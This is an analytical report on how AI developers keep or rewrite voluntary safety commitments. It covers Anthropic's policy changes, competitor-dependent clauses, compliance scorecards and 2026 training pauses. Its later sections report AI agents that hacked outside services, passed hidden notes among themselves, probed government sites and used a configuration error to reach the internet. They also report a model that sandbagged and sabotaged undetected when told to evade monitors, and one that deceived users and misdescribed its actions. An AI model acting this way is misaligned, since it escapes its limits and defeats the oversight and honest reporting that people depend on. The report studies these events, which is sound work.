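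Anthropic published the first report in February 2026 and the second in August, within the promised interval of three to six months. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) devotes more than 60 pages to the danger that its models might work against the company's wishes in important settings.

The August report also shows how outsiders can use this information. METR reviewed a private version of the report and other unpublished data, and agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the threshold for automated research, while Anthropic said they hadn't. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, by METR's calculation, the private figures implied progress was 1.97 times as fast as before, just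 short of the doubling that defines the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed it.

The policy didn't require this review, because Anthropic didn't think any of its models had passed the threshold. METR carried it out anyway and published its disagreement. Anthropic could redact confidential information from the review, but METR could disclose whether anything had been redacted and whether that affected its findings.

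The Roadmap consists of goals that Anthropic says are not hard commitments. The company promises to report whether it meets them and to try not to lower a goal just because it can't reach it. By April 2026 it had met its goal of launching ambitious research projects on security, which didn't require any of the projects to succeed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a more demanding goal, which was to build an internal system at least as good at getting past its weapons classifiers as all the outsiders in its bug bounty program, which pays people for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic finished the system in October, almost three months early.

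Anthropic set that goal, ran the comparison and judged the result. GovAI objects that Anthropic is largely "grading its own homework" but still values the Roadmap because its goals are much more specific than the undefined upper safety levels it replaced.

The new promises have changed quickly too. In April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of its directors, the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. In May it rewrote the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Previously, a model met the threshold if it could give significant help with a weapon far more destructive than COVID-19. Now the model has to be able to replace scarce human experts, but the weapon no longer has to be that destructive. In July Anthropic dropped its promise to show the unredacted reports to all regular-clearance staff and promised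 instead to show them to at least 200 employees. Other staff get a version with minimal redactions.

Anthropic attributed the July change to its growth and the sensitivity of some information. That seems reasonable, since each extra reader makes a leak more likely. But Anthropic still weakened one of its transparency promises less than five months after making it. The change saved little or no money, so expense alone can't explain every revision.

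### Three promises that depend on competitors

Version 3.0 has an appendix with three scenarios about competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research.

| Scenario | What Anthropic must believe | What it promises | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it has a significant lead |
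| Competitors are careful | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed the competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it can do so |
| A competitor has a better protection | There is strong evidence that the protection is significantly better and that Anthropic could adopt it at comparable or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

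In the first scenario, Anthropic may have to give up its lead but shouldn't fall behind. How long the promise delays Anthropic depends on how long leads last. The median model at the top of Epoch AI's index stayed there for about seven weeks. If leads among highly capable models are similarly short, the delay might typically be only a few weeks.

The second scenario is more demanding. If Anthropic's protections were worse than its rivals', the rivals could continue while it caught up. This commitment resembles the conditional pause in the Aster and Birch example, where each company would hold back as long as it could see the other doing the same. But the condition covers every relevant competitor, so one careless competitor would release Anthropic from its promise. If four rivals had highly capable models and each had an independent 80% chance of being able to show that its models were safe,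 there would be only a 41% chance that all four could.

The third scenario makes cost an explicit condition. For example, if Google could run a new monitoring system for $100 million a year because it designs its own chips, but Anthropic would have to pay $300 million, Anthropic wouldn't have to try to match it. If the system cost both companies $300 million, Anthropic would have to make a significant effort to match it, but could keep developing and releasing models in the meantime. In terms of the condition C + L ≤ P, Anthropic accepts some direct cost, C, but avoids L, the loss from falling behind.

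Anthropic would also need to know what the system cost Google. Companies rarely publish such figures, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether Anthropic had broken this promise.

None of the scenarios requires a delay if several companies are equally advanced and one of them can't show that its models are safe, which may well be the most likely situation. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the scenarios don't cover. It called this a clarification, because nothing in version 3.0 had prevented it from pausing. The addition makes Anthropic's attitude clearer but doesn't oblige it to do anything.

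These clauses may soon matter. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for automated research, according to Zinner. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A document dated the day before said that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, hadn't met the threshold, although the company was uncertain. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications, so it wasn't clear which scenario, if any, applied.

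### How other companies wrote rivals into their frameworks

Other companies besides Anthropic also made their protections depend on competitors. Williams and colleagues found that six companies published frameworks between October 2024 and April 2025 that did so explicitly or implicitly. The table covers Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI.

| Company | Date of the first such passage | How rivals could affect its protections |
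|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Its adoption of the framework's measures could depend on whether others adopted similar ones |
| Meta | February 2025 | A model counted as critical only if a disaster couldn't happen without that particular model |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It could lower its safeguards if a rival had an equally dangerous model without comparable ones |

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had no such passage. The one added in 2025 requires OpenAI to judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to acknowledge the change publicly. OpenAI also promises to remain more protective than the rival and to share information that supports this claim. It could therefore lower its safeguards in response to a careless rival, but not to the rival's level.

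In September 2025, Google DeepMind removed its general statement about waiting for other organisations. It kept a narrower option to adjust the security of a model whose abilities weren't meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. This exception is sensible because a thief gains little by stealing a model similar to one anyone can already get. The revision also shows that companies don't always loosen their promises.

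Meta built the comparison with rivals into its threshold. A model that could help cause a particular disaster might count as critical if Meta were the first company to have one, but might never reach the threshold if a rival already had an equally dangerous model. In that case, Meta wouldn't need an exception. Williams and colleagues note that it was unclear how Meta applied this test in practice.

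Microsoft said it would consider how much more help a model gave than existing tools, including models that anyone can download. Amazon made a similar comparison with publicly available research and tools, which might include other companies' models.

Google DeepMind and Meta have both published newer frameworks since then, so their entries in the table describe what they promised in 2025.

### Judging marginal risk against a rival

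All these passages rely on marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a baseline. The baseline might be a world without AI, the models that existed in 2023, or the company's own previous model. Using a rival's model as the baseline is unusual. Williams and colleagues point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. European transport rules instead require a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing ones.

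The argument for comparing a company's AI models with its rivals' is that an attacker refused by one company can go to another. Williams and colleagues say that a company that wants to lower its protections for this reason has to establish three things.

First, the rival's model must have crossed the capability threshold. This is hard to establish even for a company's own model, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4. For a rival's model, a company might have to rely on published test results, which may exaggerate the model's abilities or come from tests that aren't comparable. If it overestimates the rival's model, it will lower its own protections when it shouldn't.

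Second, the rival must lack equivalent protections. Companies keep some measures secret, and an outsider can't find all of them by using the model. Two companies may also reach the same level of safety by different methods, such as removing dangerous material from the training data or training the model to refuse. Williams and colleagues add that companies don't seem to have rigorous ways to measure even their own protections.

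Last, the company has to show that lowering the protections wouldn't meaningfully increase the total risk. It has to decide what "meaningfully" means, which protections it can reduce and by how much. The conclusion also depends on the kind of harm. A chatbot that sometimes gives dangerous advice to people in distress harms more people as it gains users, so a second careless company adds to the damage even if the first is just as bad. Two models can also be more dangerous together than separately if each can do part of a harmful task that the other can't.

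Even if a company gets all three steps right, small changes can add up. Suppose each company considers a 3% increase in risk too small to matter, and together they make ten such changes over several years. The total risk would rise by about 34%. Protections could also fall suddenly if one company relaxes its own and several others respond at once.

This is a strong case against letting companies make the comparison in private, but a weaker one against comparisons that outsiders can check. Anthropic took a step toward checkable comparisons in version 3.0. If it relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead when the industry's risk is high, it must describe how its models and protections compare with its competitors', and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve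 the Risk Report, though they still face the same shortage of information about rivals.

### Anthropic's case for dropping the promise to pause

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said its biggest change was the move away from implied promises to pause. Anthropic's main argument for this change is the collective-action problem, since a pause by one developer could leave less careful ones in the lead. Anthropic (2026) also gives reasons from the company's experience with the old policy.

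Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act. But it sometimes couldn't tell whether a model had reached one. This happened with biological weapons, where laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the results came in. Governments had also moved slowly.

Another argument is that if a company must pause once it admits a model has reached a threshold, its managers have a strong reason to decide that the model hasn't quite reached it. A company that can admit this without pausing may be more honest about the danger.

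Anthropic's announcement in November gives this argument some support. The company said it had met the threshold for automated research before any released model had clearly done so. It might have been less willing to say this if meeting the threshold had meant stopping. But it made the statement in a document for investors, where hiding an important fact can lead to legal trouble. Investors may also like to hear that a company's AI is making its research faster.

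GovAI describes three choices that Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise, paused when necessary, and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used its exception, which would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and added other measures. GovAI's researchers first reacted rather negatively to the rewrite, but came to prefer the third choice because they thought honesty was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep.

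### The case against

Critics answer that a promise is worth little if a company can rewrite it when keeping it is about to become expensive. The point of promising in advance is to bind the company when it would rather not keep its promise. According to GovAI, some people complained that Anthropic had let the public believe its promise to pause was firmer than it was. GovAI agrees that the company failed to correct that impression.

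The timing supports the critics. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's job, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, it removed the threshold. Less than nine months after that, it announced that it had met the much higher threshold of doubled progress. Under the old policy, meeting that threshold would probably have required either a pause or security against state hackers.

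The first of these events is weaker evidence for the critics than it looks. Crossing the lower threshold would have required Anthropic to write a detailed case that it had made the risk of a model pursuing its own goals acceptably low. The company was already writing reports on sabotage by its strongest models, so removing the threshold didn't save it much work. The higher threshold is better evidence for the critics, because Anthropic escaped a much more burdensome duty shortly before it would have applied.

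Anthropic admits that it changed the policy before reaching the higher safety levels, and argues that this was the honest time to do it. It says it could have defined the missing levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Critics could reply that it had a third option, which was to leave the promise in place and publicly fail to meet it. That would have damaged its reputation more, and a voluntary promise has force because companies fear such damage.

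GovAI was less worried than others about losing the promise, partly because it had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If most people had shared that view, dropping the promise would have harmed the public little. But employees, customers and lawmakers who believed the promise may have trusted the company more than they should have. GovAI also fears that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises without becoming more open in return.

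Anthropic's chief executive has since defended a position between the two. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues for slowing it down. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. That is still a kind of conditional pause, but only the company can judge whether the condition is met, and he made the promise in an essay, not in the policy.

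### Did cost cause the changes?

Anthropic's explanation nearly matches the prediction that companies keep promises that cost little and rewrite those that cost a lot. Anthropic says it put the level 3 protections in place "at reasonable costs", and it kept its promise to maintain them. It doubted that it could reach the higher levels alone, and it made its promises about those levels conditional.

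But the promises Anthropic kept differ from those it withdrew in more than cost. Anthropic had already built the level 3 protections, so withdrawing them would have been an obvious step backwards. It had never built the protections for higher levels, so it could withdraw those promises without changing anything its customers or employees could see. Some of the highest security measures may also be impossible for a private company at any price.

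The classifier guard offers a rough way to tell these explanations apart. Anthropic kept its promise and introduced its level 3 protections in May 2025, before it had published a guard design that needed only a small fraction of the computing. That suggests a company will bear a fairly large running cost for a protection it already has, at least if the protection doesn't delay its next model. It doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if the guard had stayed expensive for years.

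GovAI lists other promises that Anthropic could have added fairly cheaply, such as requiring board approval before releasing a model above a certain level of capability. Cost is unlikely to explain their absence. Companies may avoid even cheap promises like these because they limit managers' freedom.

### When conduct departs from the text

A company can also fail to follow a policy it hasn't changed. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted four shortcomings under its first policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late and replaced some of the tests without updating the policy. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and others weren't designed to give the safety margin the policy required.

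Anthropic judged that all four failures to meet its old rules posed minimal risk, and it revised the rules in response. The new policy allowed more time between tests and replaced the fixed safety margin with a requirement for rough estimates. Someone comparing only the two texts would see that the rules had been loosened, but not that the company had already failed to meet the old ones.

A developer can also act more cautiously than its written framework requires. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up. Nine months earlier, the company had dropped its general promise to pause, and Amodei presented the new measures as voluntary. Anthropic has also begun working with outside evaluators who have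 access similar to an employee's. When Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2, the latest version of the policy was still the one from July, which mentions neither the pause nor these evaluators.

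## What compliance scorecards show about kept and broken promises

Several groups have graded AI companies on their safety promises, mostly by searching public documents for evidence. One study found evidence that 16 companies had met an average of 53% of their promises to the White House. They scored highest on labelling AI-made images and audio, and lowest on protecting their model weights. High cost is only loosely linked to low scores, because companies also skipped several promises that would have cost very little.

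### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept their commitments.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items. They looked for evidence in each company's own publications up to the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and news reports. For example, a company earned the point for empowering its trust and safety team only if it named such a team and showed that the team had enough resources or authority. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and item and agreed on 76%, and the whole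 research team settled the rest. A zero means the researchers found no adequate evidence, so the company may have kept the promise without telling anyone.

OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 45%, although both groups had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fit the commitments better. This would be a selection effect like those in the environmental programs.

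The table shows the average score for each commitment.

| Commitment | What the items ask for | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | Ways to identify AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | Reports on models' abilities, limits, risks and tests | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | Safety research, privacy, child protection, trust and safety teams | 55% |
| Information sharing | Exchanges with other companies and governments | 53% |
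| Society's greatest challenges | Research on problems such as cancer, and public education | 35% |
| Red-teaming | Attempts by staff and outsiders to make a model misbehave | 35% |
| Outside reporting | Rewards for outsiders who find flaws | 34% |
| Weight security | Secure storage, restricted access, detection of insider threats | 23% |

The watermarking score is inflated because eight of the 16 companies made no audio or image models and got full marks automatically. The other eight still averaged 84%, and six of them help run an industry group that sets a shared standard for labelling content.

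The study also gives 17% as the average for weight security. The two averages differ because Palantir has all three points in the table of scores but none in the text. By either count, at least ten companies scored zero. OpenAI and Microsoft each earned two of the three points by describing a secure research environment and controls on who can use it.

Companies sometimes claimed more credit than Wang and colleagues gave them. Meta said it had met the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who find security flaws, but didn't say whether they covered flaws in its AI systems.

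### Grades for the safety frameworks

The White House study compares promises with evidence of conduct, while *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the promises themselves. Researchers from the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Commitments worded as "we will" scored higher than those worded as "we may consider".

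The median framework scored 18%. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI's at 33%, and Cohere's scored lowest at 8%. The standard was deliberately high, but a framework that combined the best existing answer on every criterion would have scored 54%.

Ten of the twelve companies got at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI got the highest score, 50%, for their promises to halt development if protections aren't ready. The other eight got 25% or less. Anthropic was scored before it dropped its general promise to pause.

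Some of the lowest scores were for promises that cost little to keep. Eight companies scored zero on having an executive in charge of risk, and all twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Companies may again be protecting their managers' freedom.

G42, an Emirati company, came third overall, although SaferAI had helped write its framework. Companies outside the five leading developers scored highest on 16 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that these companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

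### The latest index of company practice

The most recent broad scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) is newer but narrower. It grades how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

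On a scale where a C is worth 2 points and a D is worth 1, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-minus, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Converted to points, the nine companies' grades averaged about 1.6 for sharing information and 0.4 for preparing for existential risks, with the other four areas between 1.0 and 1.3. This fits with companies doing the cheap things first. But the low score for existential risks may also reflect the difficulty of the problem, because nobody yet knows how to control an AI system much more capable than people, however much a company spends.

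The experts found that no company had run trials with human volunteers on the flagship models in the index, and almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests. Human trials are slow and expensive, so their absence fits the cost explanation. But only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy, which is one of the cheapest items in the index.

### Late and missing reports

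xAI had promised in its framework to share the results of its tests. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports them. Grok 4 also performed above the cyberattack thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and the final version, published the next month, no longer contained those thresholds. Stelling and colleagues don't report any explanation from xAI.

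Keeping a promise to publish a model card can take more work than writing the card, which is quick once the tests are finished. The card can reveal that a company did few tests, or that its model lacks protections it needs, so the work can include fixing whatever problems readers find.

Google released Gemini 2.5 in 2025 without sharing safety information at launch. The version of Google DeepMind's framework that SaferAI graded doesn't promise to publish test results, but Google had told the White House in 2023 that it would report publicly on its most powerful new models, including their safety tests.

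Outside testing can also come late. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing one of its models only "after some period of broad internal use". No other company said how its outside tests related to internal use, so OpenAI's rivals may have done the same or worse.

Other companies are late with the framework itself. Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) both signed the Seoul agreement but still had no framework in June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence. Neither Mistral nor xAI answered the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

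### Sorting the items by cost

None of these scorecards measures what a promise costs, but a reader can sort each item into one of the five kinds of cost by asking these questions in order and stopping at the first yes.

1. Does the item require the company to stop or postpone training or release? If so, the main cost is delay.
2. Does it require the product to refuse requests, or the company to turn users away? The cost is lost or annoyed customers.
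3. Does it consist of giving outsiders information, or of setting up a way to do so? The cost is disclosure.
4. Must the company repeat the work for each model, or keep staff on it permanently? It is a running cost.
5. If every answer is no, it is one-off engineering.

Under this rule, the four items in the White House study on watermarking, secure storage of weights and limits on access to them are one-off. The items on information sharing and public reporting are disclosure, and the other 13 are running costs. The table also shows the range of SaferAI's scores for the closest part of the frameworks. It leaves out the automatic watermarking points.

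| Main cost | White House items | Share of points earned | Closest part of the frameworks | Framework scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off engineering | 6 | 56% | Weight security | 0–74% |
| Running cost | 13 | 39% | Testing for dangerous abilities | 0–64% |
| Lost or annoyed customers | 0 | None | Misuse safeguards | 10–40% |
| Disclosure | 11 | 60% | Sharing test results | 0–77% |
| Delay | 0 | None | Halting development | No higher than 50% |

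The White House study can't test the most important part of the prediction, because none of its items requires a company to delay a model or turn away customers. In the frameworks, even the best promises about either get fairly low scores. That fits the prediction, but SaferAI graded how firm and specific the promises were, not whether companies kept them. Stelling and colleagues offer another explanation for the low scores on misuse safeguards, that companies can copy weight security from ordinary cybersecurity but have no similar established practices to copy for safeguards.

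Items with the same kind of cost often have very different scores. Watermarking and the two one-off items on weight security all require engineering work, but companies earned 84% of the points for watermarking and 28% for the weight security items. Among the items with running costs, 12 of the 16 companies showed that they advance AI safety research, while none showed that it supports efforts to help citizens understand AI, even though a research team almost certainly costs more than a public education program.

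The pattern makes more sense if companies weigh a commitment's benefits against its costs, and consider whether outsiders can see if they keep it. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which helps sell the models, but only five reported their safety evaluations. Safety research can attract skilled staff and improve a product. Customers can see whether an image carries a label, but not who has access to the model's weights.

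### How much the objections explain

Secrecy about security can be prudent, since a detailed description of a company's defences would help a thief. Such secrecy could explain all of the low score for weight security, but little of the overall result. If all 16 companies had secretly met all three items, the average across the study would rise only from 53% to 61%. A company can also say that it has a program to detect insider threats without revealing how it works. Secrecy doesn't explain the 34% for outside reporting, because a reward for finding flaws works only if people know about it.

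Vague promises are also easy to keep. The White House commitments ask companies to advance safety research, advance privacy and protect children, without specifying how much is enough. Meta earned the point on children for working with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Companies earned 69% of the available points on these three items and 52% on the rest. Vagueness seems to have raised some scores, but leaving out the three items would lower the overall average by less than two percentage points.

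The most serious objection to scorecards is that they measure what companies disclose instead of what they do. In principle this could explain most of the zeros in the White House study, and the rankings change with the evidence a grader uses. SaferAI put Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while the Future of Life Institute put Meta well below Google DeepMind. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes direct attacks on four models' safeguards. Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards withstood the attacks, while xAI's and Google's were each broken for under $300. These results match the institute's ranking for Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI but make Google look much worse.

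The objection doesn't apply to public reporting, because the companies had promised to publish. A company that didn't publish a report on its safety tests broke that promise, whatever it did in private. Sixteen companies reported their models' abilities, while five reported their safety evaluations. That gap is therefore the best evidence in these scorecards that companies keep the promises that help them sell.

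Someone would have to look inside the companies to check their weight security and internal testing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. A company could show such an auditor how it guards its weights without revealing those defenses to potential thieves.

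## What happened when developers paused or withheld models in 2026

Several events in 2026 tested whether a company will delay a model when its own policy calls for it, which the scorecards don't measure. OpenAI delayed Astra after finding that the model might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks by itself. OpenAI also paused some of its training twice and cancelled the next version of Astra. Anthropic paused some training too, and kept its strongest model from the public for about two months. Most of these pauses lasted weeks, covered only part of the company's work and followed an embarrassing incident, so they are modest evidence that companies keep costly promises.

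### The finding about Astra

The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also broke into four other services. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other notes for months on a message board that staff didn't know about.

Astra, which OpenAI hadn't yet released, was not involved in the attack. But it did so well on hacking tests that OpenAI concluded on August 6 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI announced this the next day.

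A model reaches that threshold if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. By September 1 OpenAI was confident that Astra qualified. In one test by experts, Astra found new flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a single file.

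As it does at the Critical threshold for biological weapons, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate protections. Specifying a safeguard is much easier than building one, so a company could in principle write its new standard and resume development within a day. A stricter passage in the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, even if the company never plans to release the model.

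OpenAI listed new controls, such as isolated test environments, limits on network access and better encryption of the model's weights, and paused only the Astra work that didn't yet meet them. That probably satisfies the wording of the promise, though someone who remembered only the word "halt" would have expected a broader pause. It is hard for outsiders to judge, because OpenAI's announcement described the controls in general terms and gave no measure of when they would be good enough.

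### What stopped and what continued

Several stoppages overlapped in July and August. The table combines OpenAI's account of August 18 with its update of September 1.

| Work | What OpenAI did | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet | Stopped them right after the Hugging Face incident | In stages, some of it fairly quickly |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Stopped it for two weeks | Apparently by August 18 |
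| The largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Put it on hold | August 28 |
| Astra work that fell short of the new security controls | Paused it on August 7 | In stages, with much of it still waiting on August 18 |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Held them back | Still on hold on September 1 |
| Other small-scale training and evaluations | Continued under stricter controls | Did not stop |
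| Products on sale and other research | Continued | Did not stop |

OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to its new, more secure systems first, so some of that work could restart while other projects waited. It didn't publish the total cost of the pause. Experts told Fortune that just the computing used to investigate the hack probably cost $4 million to $15 million, which is very little for a company that takes in $10 billion a quarter.

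### Did the framework cause the delay?

The dates suggest that the two-week training pause had little to do with the framework. On August 18 OpenAI described the pause as already finished, so it must have begun by about August 4, before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. OpenAI later said the pause followed the Hugging Face incident and gave it time to secure its training systems. In the week of the Astra announcement, an OpenAI employee told a security conference that the company had begun "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

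The framework better explains the delay to Astra itself, which hadn't attacked anyone. OpenAI had defined the threshold long before any of its models came close to it. The day after concluding that Astra might have reached the threshold, OpenAI paused some work and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. Without a threshold, staff might have treated the results as good news about a new product.

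But OpenAI would probably have delayed Astra somewhat anyway. Releasing a model even better at hacking a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack, without new protections, would have been reckless and brought terrible publicity. A source told Axios that the attack had started a broader change in how AI companies thought about scaling up safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). The White House was also developing a process for evaluating models before release. Some people in the industry credited a letter in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked for a way to slow development (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

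OpenAI said that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the attack. It has an obvious reason to say it followed its own plan, but that may still be partly true. The framework probably determined what OpenAI tested for and what it told the public, while the attack made its managers more willing to stop work.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that by August 18 OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, because its models were reaching thresholds it had imagined years earlier. The new version may be stricter, since OpenAI wants more evidence of good behaviour throughout training. But OpenAI could also use the rewrite to loosen its promise to halt, which had just begun to burden the company.

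### Why OpenAI released Astra

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, which was 27 days after it announced its finding. The delay was less than 27 days if OpenAI would have needed some of that time anyway.

OpenAI had decided that its safeguards were strong enough, partly because of a test based on the Hugging Face attack. The test gave models extremely difficult hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the security systems around them. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to cheat in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, but Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that finding no failures in its tests doesn't prove a model is reliable in other settings.

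OpenAI had also found that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. In its safety overview, OpenAI reported that Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected.

This weakened one of the main safeguards OpenAI relied on. OpenAI released Astra anyway, pointing out that most of these results came from tests in which the company had told the model to hide, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. The decision doesn't seem to have broken a promise, because the framework lists possible responses to models that hide their abilities or undermine their safeguards but doesn't require the company to stop when monitoring gets harder. A framework can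 delay a model over a danger it names but have little effect on one it treats as a subject for research.

### The September training pause

On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. A few hours later, it said it had paused training of its latest models (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In one incident, agents found keys for accessing government data through the Department of Education. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. The incidents did not appear to expose confidential information.

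Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives a more direct cause of the pause. Earlier in September, a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access, even though OpenAI had spent much of the summer building barriers to prevent this. During the pause, OpenAI told teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. Training resumed on October 1, without internet access.

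In both accounts, OpenAI stopped because of incidents, not because a model had crossed a capability threshold. The pause ended six days after the company announced it, though it may have begun a little earlier. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the pause applied to training in which the most capable models use tools. The company had released two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, that week, and it held its annual developer conference during the pause. Anthropic had resumed most of its paused training by the start of the month.

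OpenAI had said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, but outsiders had no way to check whether it had met that condition. It restarted on October 1 but did not announce this until October 23. A joint pause, like the one between Aster and Birch, would be easier to sustain if rivals learned of a restart sooner.

The day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, said they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this.

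### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI confirmed the decision. The model could handle harder tasks with less help, but in testing it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users about its work. OpenAI chose to work on making its next models safer instead.

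Withholding GPT-6.1 probably cost OpenAI less than it appears to have when compared with a pause, because the product it gave up was a model that lies about its work, which is also a bad product. A company that asks an AI agent to reconcile its accounts saves little if an employee has to check every entry afterwards. The decision also fits a criticism Mowshowitz made in July. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, he praised OpenAI for pausing internal use of a model while it built new safeguards, but complained that companies respond to misaligned models only when the models cause practical problems for a planned release.

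It isn't clear whether the framework influenced the decision. Its thresholds are based on a model's capabilities, but GPT-6.1 failed because of its behavior. The framework does require protections against misaligned models at higher capability levels, but Jain referred to a general standard for anything the company releases.

OpenAI also released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, between 17 and 47 days after GPT-6.1 would have gone on sale. The new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI's figures in Rojas (2026), *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*.

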